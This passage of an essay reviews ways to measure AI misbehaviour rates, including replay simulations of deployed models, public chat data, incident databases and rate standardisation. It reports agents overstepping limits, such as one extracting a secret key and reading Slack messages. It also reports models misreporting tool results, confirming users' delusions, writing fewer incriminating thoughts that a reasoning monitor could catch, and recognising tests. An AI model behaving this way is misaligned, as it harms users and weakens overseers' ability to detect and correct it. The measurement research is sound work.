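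A harder test is whether the simulation beats the lazy guess that the new model will behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues scored both forecasts with the formula

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies graded after release, and K is the number flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average it was no better than the lazy guess.

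That average depends heavily on two common behaviours. The simulation gained most on misreported tool results, but lost slightly more than that on statements the model's reasoning treated as untrue. Without the second behaviour, it would have done better overall than a forecast of no change. Many of the other rates hardly changed between the two models, which made that forecast hard to beat.

The simulation did better at predicting large changes in behaviour. Across the three releases, 13 of the measured rates for forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them. OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, got seven right. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the existing tests nine, neither much better than chance.

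However, before a release, a company has only the forecasts to indicate which rates are about to change a lot. For eight behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight rates moved in the forecast direction. The 12 out of 13 result comes from comparing simulations of the new and old models, which cancels some of their shared errors. That is probably the better way to use the method, though it estimates the change in a rate rather than the rate itself.

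### Did the users change, or was the simulation wrong?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product, which is an engineering problem, or because people ask the new model for different things. If the second cause dominates, open-ended use may be too unstable for a rate measured on one model to apply to the next.

To separate the two causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of use. This splits the error into two factors:

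actual ÷ forecast = (actual ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ replay of old conversations)

The first factor compares the live product with a simulation of the same model on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates flaws in the simulation. The second compares two simulations of one model that differ only in the conversations, so it isolates changes in what users asked. (It also includes any effect of the old model's earlier replies, which remain in the old conversations.)

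With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in the conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the simulation must have contributed at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main flaw was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

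This bears on Khlaaf's objection that general models have no defined operating envelope. ChatGPT's users could type whatever they liked, yet the change in what they asked since the previous winter moved no measured misbehaviour rate by more than about 2.5-fold. Human drivers' injury-crash rate differs by more than that between Phoenix and San Francisco. The overall rate can stay fairly steady even when millions of people use a model in unpredictable ways.

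The period was short, though, with the old conversations running from December 2025 to the end of January and the new ones coming from two weeks in March. The product stayed much the same during that time, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result might not hold if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. A factor of 2.5 is also too large for some purposes, since an airline whose accident rate rose by that much would face an investigation.

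Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, they varied more between weeks within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users weren't the only possible cause. A figure such as "17.9 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2" is therefore an average over particular weeks and should include the dates.

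OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, forecasts that graders would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol as harassment. The simulation had improved by then. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of only 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. For similar reasons, comparing the 8.6 with the 63.4 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 doesn't show that harassment fell by almost nine-tenths.

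### Agents with tools

Replaying a chat is easy because the new model only has to write text. A coding agent's job is harder to replay because it can involve hundreds of steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. By the time anyone replays the job, the files have changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

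Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the agent's tools by making up a plausible result for each command the agent issued. The simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. The test used about 120,000 coding jobs that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

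To check how realistic the simulated runs were, the researchers showed another model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% with all of the information, about what guessing would produce. Replaying GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This shows that the simulator can reproduce the rates of a model already in use. Forecasting a new model's rates is harder, because the new model may take a different path through the job.

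OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks, each replayed with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for severe misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages.

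These events are closer to accidents than a rude reply is, and the difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance. Both models worked on identical tasks, so a change in use can't explain it either. But the monitor detects misbehaviour largely from the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that the monitor now misses.

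Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. That doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the fall is slightly larger, at 57%, when runs in which either model showed these signs are left out. OpenAI treats the figures mainly as evidence about its own offices, because outside customers use the agent differently.

### Conversations from 2023

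Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, but they might be able to use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and users agreed to the release of their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misalignment rates in the graded replies with the models' real rates.

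The WildChat conversations were two to three years old and came from people who volunteered to share them. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. They still predicted the real rates to within about threefold on average for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the parallel analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although no model in the original chats had behaved that way.

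The WildChat rates were less useful for predicting which of two models would show less of a given misbehaviour. Those predictions were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could also be far off, and the range that covers 95% of them extends from about eleven times too low to about eleven times too high.

Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents as for the other categories. The six include false claims about tools, promises to work in the background and calculator hacking. A few very large errors probably dominate the raw figure, which is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all kinds of dishonest or otherwise misaligned conduct. Larger errors for these behaviours make sense, because people in 2023 mostly chatted with models that had no tools, so their conversations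 contain few situations in which a model could lie about a tool.

The objection that use is unstable is partly right. What people want from a chat seems to have changed slowly enough for old conversations to remain informative. But giving models tools created situations that the old record hardly contains, as Ariane 5 did for software reused from Ariane 4.

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare companies, because anyone with access to the models can run the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical. GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the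 ranking, but that model could share the same bias.

### False beliefs and scripted decisions

Anthropic has measured something closer to harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for those that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values.

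A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for beliefs means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. In one group of conversations, users who thought they were under surveillance described ordinary technical glitches, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

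Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the rate at about one in 2,100 for distorted moral judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. In the typical case involving actions, Claude wrote a person's private messages word for word.

The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the share was close to zero. If all the programmers moved to a separate product, the overall rate would rise by about two-thirds, even if Claude behaved exactly as before. Comparing two periods would therefore require calculating both rates with the same mix of subjects.

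Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users had taken a step they seemed to regret, often after sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote "It wasn't me". These figures are the closest anyone has published to an accident rate for ordinary use of a general assistant. They are probably too low, because most people who regret a message won't go back and tell the chatbot. They also rely on users' accounts, which nobody checked.

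Complaints would have been a poor substitute for reading the conversations. Among the chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept rating the conversations favourably.

Those ratings are also the only source for a trend, since Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or people may have begun to confide in it more. Better models may also have given users fewer simple mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated.

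### How much rests on the grader

With 1.5 million conversations, chance would move the figure of 0.076% by only about 0.004 percentage points in either direction. The definition of "severe" matters far more. When people checked Opus 4.5's ratings, over 95% were within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts ratings of "moderate" and "severe" for the same conversation as agreement. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 245, five times as often as severe. A grader that was slightly quicker to call something severe could therefore make the headline rate several times higher.

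Replacing the grader has a similar effect. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) tested several OpenAI models as judges of ChatGPT's replies. The more capable models came closer to human experts' ratings of severity and found more of the real problems. A company that upgrades its grader every year could report rising misbehaviour from an assistant that hadn't changed, unless it regraded a sample of the old conversations.

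Measuring some categories also depends on access to the model's reasoning. A grader must read that reasoning to catch a model stating something the reasoning treats as untrue, and outside researchers generally can't read it. In the WildChat test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it made the errors for concealed uncertainty about three times as large.

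Rates from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI's graders flagged 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, while Anthropic's figure for severe distortion of beliefs is 76 per 100,000 conversations. These figures don't show that Claude is 15 times as dangerous, because OpenAI counted single replies and Anthropic counted whole conversations, some of which ran to 50 exchanges or more. Anthropic's definition also includes invented information, and the two assistants may have quite different users.

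Both companies left out much of their models' use. Williams and colleagues covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, products that other firms build on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's study covers only consumers. The studies therefore miss the airline chatbots and hospital tools through which many people use these models, and nearly all agents working for outside customers. People who choose temporary chats may well ask more sensitive questions than those who don't.

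Outsiders also have to take the figures largely on trust. They can run a similar test with WildChat, but only OpenAI could show that the test works, because only OpenAI had the real rates to compare it with. To their credit, Williams and colleagues reported results that were unfavourable to their method. They disclosed that a copying error in an early version of their analysis had made the simulation look better, and they published the corrected, weaker result.

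Most of the flagged replies probably hurt nobody. A needless request for confirmation, for example, wastes only a few seconds. These studies measure the first link in the earlier chain from wrong answers to harm very well, but mostly don't measure the later links. Sometimes the conversation shows them. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, and the user came back to report that all the data had gone.

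### Tests designed to provoke failure

Safety reports usually emphasize failure rates from difficult tests, which are much higher than these. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden graphic violence in 16.9% of the conversations OpenAI had selected as challenging for that category. In ordinary use, the rate was 13.7 per 100,000 replies, about one-thousandth as high. Both rates can be right because they were measured on different sets of conversations.

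Failure rates on challenging prompts and in real use can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent crime more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated model did significantly worse in simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, but that trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

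Models can also usually recognise such tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of runs in every conventional test they tried as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that behaves better when it classifies a conversation as a test would therefore have fewer chances to do so in a replay.

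Difficult tests are still necessary for rare and severe failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages, and a test can create a dangerous situation that might otherwise take years to arise. But the share of failures in such a test depends on how hard the testers tried to cause them.

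## Estimating a trend from public records alone

Without the companies' logs, outsiders have to work from news reports, lawsuits, a few company statistics and rough estimates of how many people use each product. They may be able to tell from these whether the accident rate is rising or falling, but they can't calculate the rate itself.

The formula for reports of drug reactions (exposure E × true rate r × reported share q) shows why. Comparing two years gives

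(reports₂ ÷ reports₁) ÷ (E₂ ÷ E₁) = (r₂ ÷ r₁) × (q₂ ÷ q₁)

If people report the same share of cases in both years, whether 50% or 0.5%, the last factor is 1 and the left-hand side gives the change in the true rate. But if reports double while use quadruples, the true rate might have halved, or journalists might have become half as likely to cover each case.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues turn this idea into a method in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. If the question is too narrow, few records may match it exactly. For example, a database may contain few cases of teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, but many cases involving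 adults or suicide attempts.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, preferably from a direct count by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. If there is no such count, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, and it falls into one of four categories.

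| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't tell which way either trend goes, the case is unclassifiable. The categories describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" harm can still affect more people every year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main example is the number of conversations, in each of 2024 and 2025, in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

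Incident databases were of little use for counting these conversations. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that the 2025 entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries that weren't about single events. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD's incident database had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

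Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimates from ChatGPT's weekly user counts, which were about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. They kept the roughly 18% of users who are American, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up the count to include other chatbots. This gave a rise from 34 million to 243 million American users a week. Applying OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

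OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every month of both years. The threefold rise in exposure therefore comes entirely from growth in users, and the estimate would miss any change in how often people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

To estimate harm, the researchers multiplied each month's conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests. They put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56 of its former level. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

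Because the researchers calculated harm from exposure, the fall mostly restates OpenAI's test results:

harm ÷ exposure = Σ (conversations × failure share) ÷ Σ conversations

The right-hand side is the average failure share, weighted by each month's conversations. It was 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025. The number of users affects it only by giving some months more weight than others.

OpenAI's test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations could be far too high. The evidence for a downward trend is stronger. The share of bad replies in the tests fell from 20% to 8% between September and October 2025, a 60% drop, and OpenAI separately estimated a 65% drop in real use.

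The larger drop came in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and there is less evidence for its size. Experts compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and found 52% fewer bad answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues used imply a reduction of 87%. With the experts' figure, harm per exposure would have fallen to roughly 0.7 of its 2024 level instead of 0.56.

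Test results and real use may have diverged on mental health too. OpenAI reports that one version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor in tests on difficult conversations but slightly better in early measurements of real use, though with low statistical confidence.

To give their conclusion a numerical weight, Mengesha and colleagues assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then draw many random combinations within those margins. They also reduce the weight on all four categories when the direction of a trend is unclear. The resulting weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

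The calculation draws harm and exposure independently, but an overestimate of users would inflate both and cancel out in their ratio. If the factor of two for harm already includes errors in exposure, correcting for the overlap would raise the weight on "mitigating" to about 80%. That would only increase confidence in the trend in OpenAI's tests, which may differ from the trend in real conversations.

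### Cases with and without a denominator

The method works better for driverless cars, because companies must report their crashes. The researchers counted 537 incidents over an estimated 57 million miles in 2024, and 1,021 over an estimated 187 million miles in 2025. The incidents mostly involved property damage. The rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and the method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

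The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate because few companies besides Waymo publish theirs. The researchers scaled up Waymo's total using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Waymo's share of crashes matches its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars. Using only one of the two shares would put the 2025 rate at either 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate falls either way.

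Three other cases were unclassifiable:

- **Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition.** The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Nobody systematically records how often state and local police, who do most of this work, search for a face.
- **AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the records in both years didn't give the size of the firm.
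- **Investment scams that use deepfakes.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report had a section on AI, which counted about 4,400 investment complaints that mentioned it.

The rate of deliberate harm is especially difficult to estimate because the exposure is the number of attempts. Criminals don't publish that number, and people who recognise a scam often delete the message without reporting it. An analyst could instead divide complaints by the number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, but that number has hardly changed since 2023, so the result would show almost the same trend as the complaints alone.

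Suppose complaints rise by half while scam attempts triple. Complaints per internet user, a fair measure of the danger to the public, also rise by half. But each attempt has become half as likely to succeed, which an analyst can't tell without knowing the number of attempts. Someone deciding whether to warn the public more often or to spend more on catching the criminals would want to know both figures.

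### Incidents compared with use

Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per vehicle-mile for the most advanced general-purpose AI as a whole. They averaged several measures of incidents into one index and several measures of use into another, setting each measure to 1 in 2023 where data existed. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the usage index to 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to use had fallen to 19.6% of its starting value.

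They then recalculated the ratio leaving out each measure, and each pair of measures, in turn. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, the only incident measures left were the companies' own disclosures, which have very little data for 2023.

This shows that no single series produced the result, but it wouldn't reveal an error that most of the series share. The researchers say their datasets "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single rate", and they present the ratio only as a comparison of growth. They also have just three annual figures.

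The incident index has four parts: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures include banned accounts, removed content, user complaints, and reports to an American child-protection centre. A banned account may mean that the company prevented some harm. A lawsuit may be about copyright, and disputes over the books used to train a model don't increase because people send more messages.

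The incident counts and the usage index also cover partly different products. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The usage index mostly measures chatbot use and companies' spending on language models. Dividing one by the other is like dividing crashes from several states by the miles driven in California.

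Only one comparison uses the same company's data for both parts of the ratio. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. The combined ratio fell by an average of more than half each year. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, in which case the true rate per message fell by more than an eighth. But the best-matched comparison gives much weaker evidence of improvement than the headline figure.

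Even this comparison depends on what counts as an incident. In 2024 OpenAI stopped letting search engines find shared chats and removed the existing links in bulk. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals, which would have made up more than 80% of the content actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Including them would have made the ratio fall much further, although they reflected a policy change, not a change in the model's behaviour.

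### Tokens and spending as exposure

The denominator should count opportunities for harm, and some usage measures do this better than others. The index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access, with spending given double weight.

Tokens are probably the worst of these. If a new model does more hidden reasoning and so uses ten times as many tokens to answer the same questions, the rate per token falls by 90% even if the same number of people are harmed. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens has grown about 320-fold. Some of that growth must reflect more work, but much of it could come from models reasoning at greater length. Token counts also include the AI built into Google's search engine, which many people see without asking for it.

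Spending at least suggests that a company found the output worth paying for. It rose about 25-fold in two years while incidents in the database roughly doubled, so recorded incidents per dollar spent fell to 8.7% of their starting level. But spending can also rise without any extra tasks if companies switch to more expensive models.

Spending estimates can also omit a lot of use. Menlo Ventures (2025), the source of the spending series, says its broader total for generative AI excludes AI features built into existing software. An accountant's use of an assistant inside a bookkeeping program could therefore lead to a recorded accident but add nothing to that total.

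The number of messages is a closer measure of opportunities for harm, at least for chats. For agents, a better denominator would be the number of hard-to-undo actions, but no one publishes a regular count of them.

### Checking news reports against official ones

All these trends are reliable only if reporters or moderators catch a steady share of incidents. Driverless cars in California offer a rare chance to check this, because companies testing there have had to report their collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

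The study's method comes from epidemic monitoring. It divides the history of each kind of harm into six phases, from no recorded cases, through rapid growth and a persistently high level, to rare cases under control. Software adjusts the incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where data are available. Experts then use the results to decide which phase each kind of harm is in.

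The news-based counts had almost no relationship with the official ones. Their monthly correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. Phases assigned from the news matched those from the official reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

This is a demanding test, since the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month. Yearly totals for all of AI are less noisy. But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes how databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, a bias that larger totals wouldn't remove. If use spreads to smaller companies and other languages, the share of incidents that reach the database could fall even if journalists work as hard as before.

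The public-health study argues that people who know the industry can do better than the software. Its researchers read the reports and picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. But they already knew the industry's history, and all three events changed how many cars were on the road. The study acknowledges that none of these events shows that the cars had become more or less dangerous per mile.

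There is no official record to check the deepfake estimate against. The software detected a rise in the adjusted risk in March 2022, and the risk stayed at that higher level for 43 months. That result depends on using GitHub stars as the measure of exposure.

New reporting laws may not help outsiders much. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires the authorities to publish the incident reports they receive. A regulator could calculate a trend from those reports while everyone else still relied on the news.

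### How large a fall is believable?

A drop in reporting could produce these ratios with no improvement in safety. To produce the ratio of 19.6%, the share of incidents that get recorded would have to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That drop is large but conceivable, since a chatbot inventing a fact was news in 2023 and rarely is now. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting in the AI Incident Database outweighs the effect of greater public interest.

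Atherton, of the AI Incident Database, told TIME that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would bias the ratio in the opposite direction. If this bias is the stronger one, safety per use has improved by more than the ratio suggests. OpenAI's own ratio is 87.5%, and an ordinary change in its detection software could account for the whole difference.

We can conclude from these records that a rise in incidents doesn't by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous per use. Use has grown so much that incidents could have quadrupled even while the risk per use fell. The records don't justify calling AI 80% safer, ranking companies, or crediting a particular safeguard.

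Incident counts from public records treat every incident equally, however large the loss. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Air Canada lost about C$650 after its chatbot gave a customer false information about its refund policy. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss per incident rose tenfold, the expected loss per use would double.

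## Combining rates when the mix of uses changes

An overall accident rate can rise even while an assistant becomes safer at everything people use it for. Suppose people use an assistant only for coding and health advice. From one year to the next, the rate of harmful events falls by a fifth in both, but health advice grows from 10% of conversations to 30%.

| | Share, year 1 | Events per 100,000, year 1 | Share, year 2 | Events per 100,000, year 2 |
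|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 1 | 70% | 0.8 |
| Health advice | 10% | 20 | 30% | 16 |
| Overall | 100% | 2.9 | 100% | 5.36 |

Weighting each use's rate by that use's share gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 in year 1 and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.36 in year 2. The assistant's overall accident rate nearly doubled even though the rate for each use fell, so a newspaper and the assistant's maker could accurately report opposite trends.

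Death rates have the same problem. *Death and Lightness*, a linguistics paper that borrows a method from demography, gives an example from New Zealand in 1966. The Maori population had a higher death rate than the rest of the country in every age group, but a lower death rate overall. This happened because a larger share of Maori were young, and young people rarely die.

### Holding the mix fixed

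Demographers deal with this by direct standardisation, which recalculates every year's overall rate using the same mix. With year 1's usage mix and year 2's rates, the example gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.32. This is a fifth lower than year 1's overall rate of 2.9, which matches the one-fifth fall in the rate for each use.

American cancer statistics use the age distribution of the population in 2000 as their fixed mix. The standardised rate for a later year is the rate that would have occurred if the population still had that age distribution (*A General formulation for standardization of rates*, 2008).

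The choice of fixed mix can determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. In the example it makes no difference to the percentage change, because both rates fell by the same proportion. But suppose the coding rate had doubled to 2 while the health rate still fell to 16. The standardised rate would then rise from 2.9 to 3.4 with year 1's mix, but fall from 6.7 to 6.2 with year 2's. A company that chose the mix after seeing the results could report whichever trend it preferred, so companies should publish the mix in advance.

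### Splitting the rise into two parts

Standardisation removes the effect of the changing mix but doesn't measure it. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to do that in 1955. Her method splits the difference between two overall rates into a rate effect and a mix effect:

R₂ − R₁ = Σ w̄ᵢ × (rᵢ₂ − rᵢ₁) + Σ r̄ᵢ × (wᵢ₂ − wᵢ₁)

Here wᵢ is the share of use i, rᵢ is its rate, the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the years, and a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the rate effect and the second is the mix effect.

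| | Average share | Change in rate | Rate effect | Average rate | Change in share | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Health advice | 0.2 | −4 | −0.80 | 18 | +0.2 | +3.60 |
| Total | | | −0.96 | | | +3.42 |

Safer answers lowered the overall rate by 0.96, and the move towards health advice raised it by 3.42. Together, these changes account for the whole rise of 2.46, from 2.9 to 5.36.

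The rate effect of −0.96 is larger than the 0.58 fall from 2.9 to 2.32 because safer health advice does more good when more people ask for it. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes a second version of the method that reports this overlap between the two changes separately. In the example, the rates contribute −0.58, the mix +3.80 and the overlap −0.76. The two-part version adds half of the overlap to each effect.

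The effects can also have opposite signs in real data. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* compares 2005–2009 with 2020–2024. The yearly dengue rate rose by 24.58 cases per 100,000 people. Higher rates within age groups added 43.91, but the changing age structure subtracted 19.33, mainly because children, who have the highest rates, became a smaller share of the population. The overall increase was therefore only a little more than half of the increase due to higher rates within age groups.

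AI companies already make similar calculations for other purposes. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compares how much Claude decides for itself in chats and in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The gap was 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of it came from people delegating more to the coding agent on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from differences in the mix of tasks.

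A simpler check is whether the rates within the riskiest subjects also changed. When Sharma and colleagues found a rise in conversations that could distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, they checked the six subjects with the highest rates. All six had become more common among the conversations that users rated, but the rates within them had risen too, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole trend.

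This arithmetic doesn't identify causes, as *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease* notes about its own use of Kitagawa's method. A rate effect of −0.96 could mean that the model improved, or that people began to ask easier health questions. If the company spent the year advertising its assistant as a source of medical advice, it would be partly responsible for the mix effect of +3.42, and it shouldn't be able to dismiss that part of the rise as a change in demand.

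### Shares from published usage studies

A provider can take the share of each use from its own logs. Outsiders have to rely on the studies that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, which are quite detailed and show that use changes fast.

OpenAI's data cover a million ChatGPT messages a month from consumer accounts. A language model sorts each message into one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports these shares from the October 2026 release:

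| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Seeking information, self-expression and other | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The last row is the remainder after the other four. Most of it is now people looking things up, which Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts at about one message in five. Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages over the same period.

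Adding up the topics that grew shows that at least 22% of use moved from one topic to another in a little over two years. The 20% shift in the worked example is therefore realistic for a general assistant, though the example assumes that the shift happens in a single year and that one use is 20 times as dangerous as the other.

Some of the apparent shift comes from people switching products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. If coding is one of the safer uses, ChatGPT's accident rate would rise as that work moved to Codex, even if the rate across all of OpenAI's products stayed the same.

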